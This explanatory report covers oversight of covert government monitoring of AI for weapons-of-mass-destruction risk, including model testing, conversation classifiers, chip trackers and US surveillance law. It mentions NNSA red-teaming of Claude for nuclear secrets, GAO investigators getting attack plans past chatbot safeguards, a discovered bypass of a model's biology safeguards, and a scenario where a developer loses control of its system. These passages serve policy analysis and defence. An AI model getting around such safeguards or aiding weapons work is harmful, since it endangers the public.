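# Oversight of secret government monitoring of AI for weapons of mass destruction risk

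## What governments monitor in AI, and why the monitoring is secret

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. Governments have tried for decades to find out who is building them, mostly by tracking materials, equipment and people. An artificial intelligence (AI) model that helps a student fix a failed laboratory protocol can give the same help to someone growing a pathogen for a weapon. A government that suspects someone is building a WMD therefore has reason to monitor AI models, the people who use them, the companies that train them (developers), and the chips and data centres they run on (compute).

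Governments do some of this monitoring openly, testing models by agreement with developers and issuing press releases about it. But if a state suspects a particular group of using AI to develop weapons, announcing that it is watching would lead the group to switch to another model, or download one and run it on its own machines. The state may instead use covert monitoring, in which it hides the monitoring itself, its targets or its methods from the people it watches. The need for secrecy is probably greatest when the suspect is another state, because a state weapons programme can employ professionals to learn how foreign agencies look for it. According to the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which the developer Anthropic cites in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, several states likely maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

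Whatever a state hides from suspects, it also hides from everyone else. An agency might read the conversations of thousands of people with no link to weapons, and none of them would know to complain. Or it might stay within the law but do the job badly, spending its time on flags (signals, from a program or a person, that a user, model or computing job may be relevant to weapons) that lead nowhere while the real project continues. From outside, a programme that fails in either way looks much like one that works. Elsewhere in government, newspapers, defendants and angry customers expose such failures, but only a small number of people with security clearances can check covert monitoring. They can do so only if the agency needed authorisation and kept records, and if they have the power to inspect those records and object to what they find.

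### How much AI helps with weapons

How much AI helps with such weapons depends on who is using it, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points to research in which current models designed working viral genomes and beat human virologists on questions about troubleshooting complex virology protocols. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, CB-1 for known kinds of weapon and CB-2 for novel ones. A model would cross CB-2 by letting a well-resourced team do without the extremely specialised experts that a novel weapon now requires. In its *System Card*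 for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and acknowledged some uncertainty. In November it reached the same view on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance. Outside reviewers noted in MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* that the Mythos 5.1 judgement relied heavily on evaluations that people have to run by hand. Only the trial had a control group, but it tested ordinary laboratory work with models that are now old for this field. Anthropic's judgements cover current models, but the company is assessing its own product. This evidence gives governments reason for concern about skilled teams, and much weaker reason to think that any amateur with a chatbot is a threat.

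### Models

The simplest thing to monitor is the model itself. Testers question it to see what it can do, ideally before its public release. In the United States the main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier partnerships with other developers. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. The agreements also allow testing after release and in classified settings.

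Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need to find out what information the model could provide if somebody later got around the safeguards, and they learn very little about that from refusals. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and they give feedback through a group of experts called the TRAINS Taskforce (for Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists members from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

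Testing AI for nuclear risk needs its own arrangement because much of the necessary knowledge is classified, and a developer can't tell whether its model has revealed a secret if nobody at the company is allowed to know it. So from April 2024, staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the US nuclear arsenal, tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. This kind of exercise, in which experts attack a system to find its weak points, is called red-teaming. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the NNSA staff worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed no leading model had entered before. The pilot later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

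This kind of testing reveals a lot about the companies but almost nothing about the public, because the testers write the questions themselves. The government sees products before competitors do and learns exactly where each company's safeguards fail, information that would be valuable to a rival or a terrorist.

Testing with a developer's consent also depends on both sides wanting to continue. In early 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. An NNSA spokesperson then said that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The dispute had nothing to do with whether the nuclear testing worked. Because a state that relies on consent can lose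 the ability to examine a developer's models for reasons like this, an agency might argue for having covert means as well.

### Users

A government can test a model to learn what somebody could do with it, but to learn what people are doing with it, someone has to look at their conversations, which the developer holds.

The best-described example grew out of the nuclear testing. After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories much as a spam filter does. The two sides had to test the classifier without the NNSA revealing secrets or Anthropic handing over its customers' conversations,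 so they used invented conversations. Anthropic generated hundreds of test cases from the NNSA's example prompts, ran the classifier on them and sent back the results. The NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the cycle. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports a test in which the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones.

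Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of real Claude traffic. It caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were sending deliberately alarming prompts. This is a more convincing test than the invented conversations, because the red-teamers didn't know the classifier was in place. The classifier also flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East, but a further step that looks at several flagged conversations together cleared them.

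The response to a flag matters more for oversight than the flag itself. A developer can dismiss the flag, refuse to answer the user, close the account or refer the case to the authorities. Until it makes a referral, a private company is enforcing its own rules on its own service. After a referral, the state holds a named person's conversations, which may cover illnesses, business plans and politics as well as physics, without having had to ask a judge for them. Anthropic's account of the nuclear classifier describes no transfer of users' conversations to the government. The NNSA supplied the knowledge of what to look for, and the company did the looking. So this isn't covert state monitoring, but a standing instruction to forward flags to the government would be enough to make it so.

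Developers try to block dangerous answers, but blocks can fail and can also stop legitimate research, so they don't replace monitoring. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked because, the company explains, sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. As a result, legitimate researchers can't use the model for that research either. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported in November that federal investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, had developed detailed attack plans with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the safeguards. Terrorist attacks are a much wider category than WMD attacks, so the finding is evidence of how well safeguards hold, but not much evidence of how far a model could contribute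 to a biological or nuclear weapon.

Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. When a person runs one on private hardware, the developer receives no conversations for a classifier or anyone else to read, so only the hardware remains visible.

### Compute

Chips are easier to track than text because they are physical, expensive and made by few companies. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China. *Uncle Sam is Watching* (Maritime Professional, 2025) contains the full report, and *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (Nusca, 2025) summarizes it. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. The Commerce Department's export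 control bureau is typically involved, sometimes with Homeland Security investigators and the FBI.

No agency confirmed any of this. The FBI and the Homeland Security investigators declined to comment, the Commerce Department didn't answer, and Dell said it wasn't aware of any such government initiative. The main claim comes from two unnamed people with direct knowledge, but other evidence supports it. Five other people in the server supply chain knew about the trackers, and another source had seen images and videos of resellers removing them. In an affidavit that the Justice Department filed in a smuggling case that month, one conspirator warns another to look very carefully for a tracker. Customs officers were using the technique as early as 1985, when, according to a court decision, they put a tracker in a crate of export-controlled equipment with a search warrant.

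The trackers served to enforce export controls. They are evidence of how covert monitoring of compute works in practice, but not that anyone uses it to look for weapons of mass destruction. Two resellers based in China told Reuters that they regularly checked diverted servers for trackers. At least some of the targets therefore already knew about the tactic, while the public, including anyone who might have asked whether it was lawful, did not.

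A tracker reveals the smuggler and also the warehouses, freight firms and buyers along the route, including those who had no part in any crime. One source said a company that isn't under suspicion may learn about the device and consent to it, but agents can also install it without the company's knowledge.

Governments can also do similar monitoring openly. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that a US lawmaker planned a bill to verify where AI chips are after they are sold. It noted that Nvidia's products are a critical ingredient of specialised AI systems that can help craft biological weapons. This connection between chips and WMD is real but loose, because the same chip can run a weapons project, a vaccine project or a chatbot, and its location doesn't show which.

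In its 2026 recommendations on automated AI research, IFP wants intelligence agencies to go much further and build their own means of monitoring foreign compute. The agencies would use intercepted signals, human informants, satellite images, infrared sensing (data centres give off a lot of heat) and an accounting of the chip supply chain to find out where foreign competitors keep large amounts of compute and how they use it. The purpose is to check compliance with international agreements on the pace of AI development. If a country agrees to limits but has an undeclared data centre, inspecting its declared ones can't show that it is complying, and only intelligence can find the undeclared one.

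IFP compares this to the way intelligence agencies support international nuclear inspectors by tracking fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The comparison is fair for finding hidden data centres but much weaker for finding weapons work, because undeclared weapons-grade uranium is suspicious wherever it turns up, while an undeclared data centre might be doing anything. Sensors that measure a data centre's power draw can help inspectors infer what type of job is running, such as training a model or serving one to customers, but can't show whether the work involves proteins for medicine or for a toxin. IFP mentions a check that would come closer to detecting weapons work, in which developers prove to one another that they haven't trained their models on certain hazardous virology data, without revealing the rest of their training data. But IFP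 describes the whole field of verification as immature, with barely 50 people working on it worldwide by some optimistic counts.

Someone who wants to know what the chips are for will sooner or later have to ask the people who run them.

### Developers

The staff of an AI company often know about a problem before any outside test detects it. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) based a set of proposals on this in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, which examines how the US government would detect an AI emergency. When they wrote, the government had only just begun testing models. In one of their three scenarios, which concerns biological weapons, users discover how to bypass the safeguards of a model that is already public.

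One proposal relies mostly on talking to people. A government agency would regularly interview employees of the leading developers, as happens in nuclear security and aviation. A hotline would have staff who could recognise an AI emergency from a caller's description. It is meant for employees like those in one of the proposal's scenarios, where a company loses control of its own system and some employees worry about national security but don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Auditors would also work inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, with privileged access to security-relevant information.

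All of these were proposals. None is covert in the strict sense, since a company would know that an auditor was working in its offices. But the public might never hear what the auditor found, and interviews would be more secret if an employee talked to the government without the employer's knowledge. An auditor with that kind of access would also see trade secrets, unreleased research and the private opinions of staff, nearly all of it irrelevant to weapons. The firms would want to know where this information goes, and so would the employees, who could lose their jobs over it.

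Governments cannot place resident auditors at foreign developers, so monitoring them relies on ordinary espionage methods. IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies improve their collection and analysis of intelligence on AI development abroad.

### What is public

None of the arrangements above is a covert programme to find AI-assisted weapons work. CAISI and the NNSA have tested models under agreements that they or the developers announced, and Anthropic published an account of its classifier. The chip trackers were covert, but they were meant to catch smugglers. The resident auditors and IFP's monitoring of foreign compute are only proposals. Outsiders can infer very little from this about whether a covert programme exists, because a government running one would not announce it.

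In August 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) counted his remarks among the clearest public signs that the agency is dealing directly with major developers. Kosiba didn't name the companies or say whether any had given the agency access to an unreleased system. Defense One pointed out that "access" is ambiguous. It might mean that the NSA uses a model through the company's own service, runs a copy inside a government network, or uses one to test the security of classified networks. The tests that the NSA helps run under a June 2026 executive order cover hacking rather than WMD, and developers may never learn the results, as Breaking Defense (2026) noted.

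Meanwhile, the public part of this monitoring has shrunk. While the White House was still completing that order, its officials told CAISI to take down the announcement of its May agreements. After the president signed the order in June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented it. This comes from unnamed sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. CAISI continued testing, but the public lost access to the results.

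### Who reviews the monitoring, and when

Several bodies can examine secret monitoring of this kind, some from inside the agencies and some from outside, and at different stages. The usual examples are American. An inspector general is an official inside a government department who audits and investigates it, and who reports to both its head and Congress. A watchdog board, such as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), reviews the agencies' surveillance from outside. Members of the congressional intelligence committees may see classified material that their colleagues may not. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) reviews foreign intelligence surveillance in secret, usually after hearing only the government.

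Courts and senior officials within an agency are mainly responsible for approving monitoring in advance. They can stop an abuse before it harms anyone, but they see only the plan, as written by the people who want to carry it out. Inspectors general, watchdog boards and committees mostly review the monitoring afterwards. If somebody kept records, they can see what the agency did, how many innocent people it monitored and whether it found anything, but any harm has already happened. Secret monitoring needs both kinds of review because an agency can honestly obtain approval for a sensible plan and then gradually depart from it over the years without anyone lying.

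According to one of Reuters' sources, agents sometimes install chip trackers with administrative approval from within the government, and sometimes ask a judge for a warrant. With a warrant, somebody outside the investigation has reviewed the reasons for the tracker, and prosecutors can more easily use the tracking data as evidence. An agency that wants to know where the chips went but doesn't plan a trial has less reason to seek a warrant.

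Legislators have a different difficulty, which is knowing what to ask about. The *CAISI Letter* (2026), from the office of Senator Ted Budd, asks about the halt to CAISI's publications and begins by referring to reports of it, even though CAISI is a civilian agency and the work was public. A covert programme may never be reported, and committees then depend on what the agencies choose to tell them or must tell them by law.

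Courts can also become involved at the end, when a prosecutor uses the results of monitoring at a trial and the defendant contests them. This is the only stage at which someone the state has monitored can argue back with a lawyer and some of the facts, and it only helps people the state decides to charge. Someone whose conversations an agency read, found harmless and kept on file will usually never find out.

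## Choosing a legal authority and setting limits

Before an agency reads a conversation or hides a tracker in a crate, its lawyers have to find a law that permits it. US law offers several, and the choice among them largely determines who can check the monitoring later. An investigator who wants a warrant has to persuade a judge, but an agency that copies the same conversation from a cable abroad may never deal with a court. A few officials usually make this choice in private.

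The table below compares the main routes. FISA is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which created the FISC. A US person is, roughly, an American citizen or permanent resident.

| Route | Possible targets | What the government can get | Who approves | Who reviews afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal warrant | Anyone, if a search will probably find evidence of a crime | Stored prompts and replies, account details, devices | A judge or magistrate | The trial court, if prosecutors bring charges |
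| Individual FISA order | A foreign power or its agent | The communications or property that the order names | The Attorney General, then the FISC | The FISC, Justice Department, inspectors general, intelligence committees |
| Section 702 | Non-US persons abroad | Communications that US companies hold or carry | The FISC approves categories and procedures; analysts choose targets | The Justice Department, FISC, inspectors general, watchdog board, intelligence committees |
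| Executive Order 12333 | Mainly foreigners abroad | Intercepted signals, informants' reports, satellite images | The agency, under rules that the Attorney General approves | Inspectors general, intelligence committees, sometimes the watchdog board; normally no court |
| Export-control and defence-production powers | Companies, shipments, products | Business records, survey answers, test results, conditions on sales | The Commerce Department, under powers from Congress and the President | Courts, if a company sues; inspectors general; Congress |
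| Voluntary agreement | Developers that agree | Models to test, and whatever else the agreement covers | The agency and the developer | Inspectors general, the GAO, Congress |
| Company referral | Users whom the developer has flagged | Whatever the developer may lawfully disclose | The developer's staff | Often nobody, unless prosecutors bring charges |

### Intelligence surveillance

An individual FISA order suits cases where the government has already identified a suspect with a foreign connection. Government lawyers must show the FISC probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis in fact, to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), they must also describe the information they want, state how long the surveillance will last and propose minimisation procedures. These procedures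 limit how long an agency keeps what it collects, who sees it and how they use it.

FISA treats a foreigner who engages in the international proliferation of WMD as an agent of a foreign power, even if no government employs that person. The clause doesn't cover US persons, so the government needs another ground to target an American, such as spying for a foreign power or preparing international terrorism. If an American plans a biological attack alone, with no foreign link, criminal investigators must therefore handle the case under an ordinary warrant.

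Section 702 does not require a separate court order for each target. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send certifications to the FISC, which name broad categories of intelligence and last up to a year. The intelligence agencies' explainer, *Section 702*, lists four certifications, covering foreign governments, counterterrorism, counternarcotics and combatting proliferation. In September 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) confirmed that the certifications the court had approved that March included WMD. The government therefore needed no new law to read the messages of a foreign weapons scientist who used a US provider. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, though agencies may keep collecting under existing court approvals until about March 2027.

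An analyst using Section 702 starts with a selector, such as an email address or phone number, and must establish that its user is a non-US person abroad who is likely to have intelligence in a certified category. Two senior analysts check the request, and the Justice Department reviews every targeting decision. Analysts can't target keywords or names, so an agency can monitor a chemist it already suspects but can't ask an AI developer for every foreigner who has discussed nerve agents. A developer using a classifier works in the opposite direction, starting with what people say and then finding out who they are. Despite these limits, Section 702 had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025 across all purposes, up from 291,824 the year before, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

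Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, sets the basic rules for intelligence collection that FISA doesn't govern, most of it abroad. Each agency follows procedures that its head issues and the Attorney General approves, including rules for information about US persons. If a technique would require a warrant in a criminal case, the Attorney General must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent before an agency can use it against an American abroad. The order doesn't require a court's approval, though other laws may. It has no expiry date and gives no power to compel a US company to hand anything over.

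Where an agency copies a conversation can matter as much as what the conversation contains. If the NSA compels a US developer to provide a foreign user's prompts, it must use FISA. If it intercepts the same prompts on a foreign network, it may be able to rely on the executive order, without involving the FISC. Officials can also try to move surveillance from one authority to another. According to the Congressional Research Service, shortly before Section 702 lapsed, the chairs of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

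### Powers over companies

Other powers cover the companies rather than their users. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry towards national defence, lets the President obtain information from businesses "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) ranks the act among the most promising tools for overseeing AI. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report how they trained powerful models, how they protected them and what red-teaming had found. The Commerce Department was requiring reports by late January 2024, but by July it had not published a proposed rule or any details. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The act was due to expire that September, so an agency that wants to use it now must first check that Congress has renewed it.

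Export controls restrict who may receive a product, and a government can use them to get concessions. In June 2026 the Trump administration learned of a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 voluntarily. Anthropic refused, and the administration imposed export controls on both. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Anthropic then shut off public access worldwide because it couldn't separate foreign users from Americans in real time. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June but reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Companies that saw this may not feel free to refuse the next voluntary request, so anyone reviewing a voluntary agreement should find out what the government would have done without one.

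In a company referral, the developer makes the first decision. US communications law generally restricts disclosure but has exceptions, including one for emergencies in which the provider reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury (De Mello Barreto, 2025, *Balancing Safety and Privacy*). Developers already make referrals. OpenAI contacted the FBI after a user described plans to hurt his former girlfriend, and a court later convicted him, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Sega's summary of Washington Post reporting. The emergency exception fits a threat like that better than most weapons cases, because someone who spends months learning to grow a pathogen may be very dangerous without ever posing an immediate danger that a moderator could identify.

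### The Fourth Amendment and chatbot logs

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Courts ask whether the government conducted a search and, if it did, whether the search was reasonable. In a criminal investigation, a reasonable search usually requires a warrant. If reading someone's chatbot history isn't a search, the amendment doesn't require the government to have a warrant or a good reason to read it.

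Modern doctrine begins with *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which investigators had recorded a man's telephone calls. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment protects people's reasonable expectations of privacy as well as their property. It later made a large exception, known as the third-party doctrine, for information that people give to businesses. The Court found no reasonable expectation of privacy in bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976), or in the phone numbers a person dials in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). It reasoned that customers who share information with a company accept the risk that the company will pass it on. If the doctrine applied fully to AI, it would leave almost every prompt unprotected, because using a hosted model requires sending the prompt to the company that hosts it.

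Courts have since narrowed the doctrine. A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that emails stored with a provider deserve more protection than ordinary business records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained seven days of records showing which phone masts a suspect's mobile had used. The Court reasoned that the records revealed too much about his life and that he had not meaningfully shared them, since a phone creates them just by being on.

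The most recent major decision is the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had a warrant ordering Google to search its location records for phones within 150 metres of the bank. After narrowing the list in stages, Google gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search and that Chatrie had chosen to share his location with Google. The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. It held that police conduct a search when they obtain location history, however short the period, and that people don't give up their privacy merely by doing "the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

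Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read the decision as setting a two-part test, under which a court should consider how sensitive the data is and whether the customer shared it because they wanted the company to see or use it. Chatbot logs are sensitive, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. The purpose of sharing is harder to judge. Users want the developer's computers to process their prompts but usually don't want its employees to read them, and they think even less about the police reading them.

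De Mello Barreto, who wrote before *Chatrie*, thought the weakest point in the case for protecting prompts was that people type them deliberately, whereas a phone records its location automatically. The decision makes this objection less serious. Google's users had to switch location history on, but the Supreme Court replied that nearly everything on a smartphone, including sending an email, requires some such step. It compared location history to emails, documents and photographs that users regard as their own even on a company's servers.

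*Chatrie* nonetheless decided only a case about location. The ACLU of Massachusetts, which welcomed the passage about emails and documents, acknowledges that it's dicta, meaning remarks that don't bind other courts. TeachPrivacy criticises the reasoning, pointing out that banks and telephones were indispensable in the 1970s too, and that customers weren't freely sharing their data with them either. State courts also disagree about search engines, the closest comparison. Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, as Fallon explains, while Colorado's highest court has ruled that such searches are private. The NACDL's *Chatrie v. United States*, an advisory from an association of defence lawyers, argues that prompts are not materially different from searches, an argument that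 helps defendants more in Colorado than in Pennsylvania.

Developers' privacy policies could also weaken users' claims. In February 2026 a federal judge ruled that a defendant's conversations with Claude weren't protected by attorney-client privilege, partly because Anthropic's policy said it might disclose prompts to the authorities. Mondaq's *AI-generated Documents May Not Be Protected By Attorney-client Privilege* describes the case. Privilege has different rules from the Fourth Amendment, but a prosecutor could make a similar argument about the latter. This probably wouldn't succeed often after *Chatrie*, because almost every online service has such a policy and accepting the argument would undo most of the decision.

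Until the courts decide, the main protection may be the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which requires a warrant for many kinds of stored message. Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the act covers both prompts and replies, since courts have long treated exchanges between a person and a website as electronic communications. Federal investigators seem to agree, since they cited the act when they sought a warrant for ChatGPT records in 2025. The FBI also obtained a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI with a warrant. Privacy advocates may be less happy that a developer that counts as a communications provider when police seek an American's prompts probably also counts as one when the NSA seeks a foreigner's under Section 702, which borrows some of its definitions of a provider from the same body of law.

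The 2025 warrant worked in reverse, from a prompt to a person. An undercover investigator knew that a child exploitation suspect had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. The warrant required OpenAI to identify whoever had asked it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). The prompt was so odd that few people could have sent it. A weapons investigator would more likely want everyone who had asked how to keep a particular toxin stable, and would receive the names of pharmacists, novelists and safety testers. *Chatrie* leaves it to lower courts to decide when a warrant covering many people is specific enough. In 2024 one federal appeals court held that a warrant for all phones in an area was an unconstitutional general warrant, the kind that lets officials search indiscriminately.

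A judge's signature doesn't guarantee a narrow search. Lopez (2026) reports in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning* that Google objected to 3,000 judge-signed location warrants as too broad, and that police didn't pursue 2,500 of them. She also describes a pending Senate bill to stop police from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. Without such a law, an agency may be able to avoid the warrant process by buying the data from a broker.

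The Fourth Amendment matters less for much of the monitoring most likely to be covert. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that it didn't protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from searches by US agents, and it probably wouldn't protect a foreign laboratory either. In 1972 the Court required a warrant for wiretaps in domestic security cases but left open whether surveillance of foreign powers needed one too. *Chatrie* also preserves the exception that lets investigators act without a warrant in an emergency. An agency would have a strong claim to that exception if it had good reason to think somebody was about to release a pathogen, but a much weaker one for a monitoring programme that had been running for three years.

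### Duties to report and duties to keep records

A government might also require developers to do some of the monitoring. The law on child sexual abuse material offers one model. Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, online providers must report any such material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but they don't have to look for it. The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict searches by private companies unless the government has pushed them into searching on its behalf. In *United States v. Rosenow*, as de Mello Barreto recounts, a federal appeals court upheld the reporting duty because providers remain free not to search.

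A duty only to report gives companies a reason not to look, since a company that finds nothing has nothing to report. De Mello Barreto raises this objection and cites WhatsApp, where encryption prevents Meta from detecting the kind of abuse material it reports from public Facebook feeds. AI developers could similarly move models onto users' own devices, or use techniques that let a computer process encrypted text without decrypting it. Google made a similar change in July 2025, when it moved location records from its servers to users' phones, and it told the Supreme Court that it can no longer answer warrants for them. The change may well have been good for privacy, but it shows how quickly investigators can lose a source of evidence when a company has a reason to stop holding the data.

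Requiring developers to search would close the gap but create a constitutional problem. If the government orders a company to scan everyone's conversations, the company is arguably searching on the government's behalf, and the reasoning in *Rosenow* no longer protects the arrangement. Heavy informal pressure could have the same effect, so reviewers have another reason to examine voluntary agreements closely.

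The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 offers another model. It made banks keep records of their customers and transactions and report transactions above certain sizes. The Supreme Court upheld it in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). De Mello Barreto identifies three considerations behind the decision: officials needed legal process to see the stored records, the duties covered specific kinds of transaction, and the records had a clear connection to law enforcement. A similar AI law would make developers keep certain logs and let investigators see them only with a warrant. Developers would have less reason to avoid examining their logs, because the evidence would exist either way.

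Neither model fits weapons very well. An image of child abuse is illegal in itself, but a question about how a virus enters a cell is usually homework or research, and a company afraid of penalties would report far too many such questions. The bank model fits poorly because a chat log may show what somebody was thinking, not just where they spent money. De Mello Barreto accepts that courts might demand stronger safeguards than they did for banks, and he suggests several. Automated systems would scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse. Developers couldn't send unflagged conversations to the government in bulk, and would have to delete collected data after a set period unless a warrant preserved it. Police could use the data only to prevent catastrophic harm. An independent board would check whether the programme was gradually expanding, and users could sue over improper access.

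The rules on scanning and bulk transfer seem the most useful, because engineers can build them into the system and an inspector can test them. The right to sue would do little in a programme that users don't know about. His proposal also puts cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in the same category as biological weapons. Signs of hacking look quite different from signs of weapons work, and a government that wants to monitor both should have to justify each separately.

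### Chemical inspections and radiation checks

Governments faced a similar problem with physical weapons when the Chemical Weapons Convention let international inspectors visit chemical plants, many of which belong to private companies. Under the 1998 US law that implements the treaty, officials first ask the owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials need an administrative warrant. They must show a judge that the treaty covers the plant and that inspectors chose it by neutral criteria, but not that anyone there has done anything wrong. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects a violation, officials need a criminal warrant, with probable cause and a specific description of the place and things they want to search.

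A law on AI could borrow this distinction by letting inspectors use an administrative warrant when they pick data centres by lot from all those above a certain size, and requiring probable cause when they suspect one company. Lopez notes that the Supreme Court has approved administrative warrants on less than the usual standard, though not for criminal investigations. However, the chemical rules depend on the owner knowing about the inspection and being able to refuse it. In a covert search the owner has no chance to refuse, so a judge would have to be involved every time, not only after an objection.

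The radiation checks that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 had no such step. In December 2005 the magazine US News & World Report revealed that since early 2002 the FBI and a nuclear emergency team from the Energy Department had secretly measured radiation at more than 100 Muslim sites around Washington, including mosques, homes and warehouses. They had done the same in at least five other cities. The teams had no warrants, and sometimes worked from mosque car parks and private driveways. Officials told the magazine they didn't need warrants because the sensors only sampled the surrounding air, and denied choosing sites by religion. According to the magazine's sources, some staff who questioned whether the programme was legal faced threats to their jobs.

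Six months before the programme began, the Supreme Court decided *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Police had pointed a thermal imager at a house from the street, looking for heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The Court held that this was a search, even though the device registered only heat and revealed nothing intimate. A radiation detector outside a house also picks up something that escapes from inside, which makes the officials' distinction look weak, at least for homes. They had a better argument for places open to the public. They could also have cited a later decision that a police dog's sniff of a car isn't a search, because it reveals only contraband. But a radiation detector can also react to someone who has recently had a medical scan or cancer treatment. No court appears to have ruled on the programme.

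An agency might try to find someone running an open-weight model at home by the heat from the hardware, but after *Kyllo* it would need a warrant to point a thermal imager at the house. A commercial data centre in the United States probably has less protection, and a foreign-owned one abroad may have none.

The Fourth Amendment offers little protection if the teams chose their sites out of prejudice. Lopez explains that judges may not consider an official's prejudice when deciding whether a search was reasonable. Other parts of the Constitution forbid discrimination, but someone who doesn't know about a search can't invoke them. An AI programme could repeat the problem without anyone mentioning religion, for example if it gave extra weight to prompts in Arabic or Farsi. Whoever approves the monitoring should therefore see the selection criteria in writing.

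### What an authorisation should state

An authorisation should name the weapons it covers, because "weapons of mass destruction" has a broader meaning in US criminal law than most people expect and includes ordinary bombs. Prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction after he and his brother set off pressure-cooker bombs. A programme meant to find biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons should list those four and say which activities count, such as producing an agent or making it spread more easily. Otherwise an agency could read the conversations of anyone interested in fireworks without exceeding its instructions.

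The document also needs a short list of other permitted uses. De Mello Barreto's complete ban would remove the temptation to use a weapons programme to look for tax evasion, but it would force an analyst who found a credible murder plot to either ignore it or break the rules. It also conflicts with providers' existing duty to report child abuse material. A narrow exception for threats to life would solve most of these problems, provided that somebody outside the programme approves each use. If the government wants a new purpose, it can ask for one openly. Congress added one for drugs in 2024 by widening FISA's definition of foreign intelligence, and the FISC approved a counternarcotics certification the following year, as ODNI describes.

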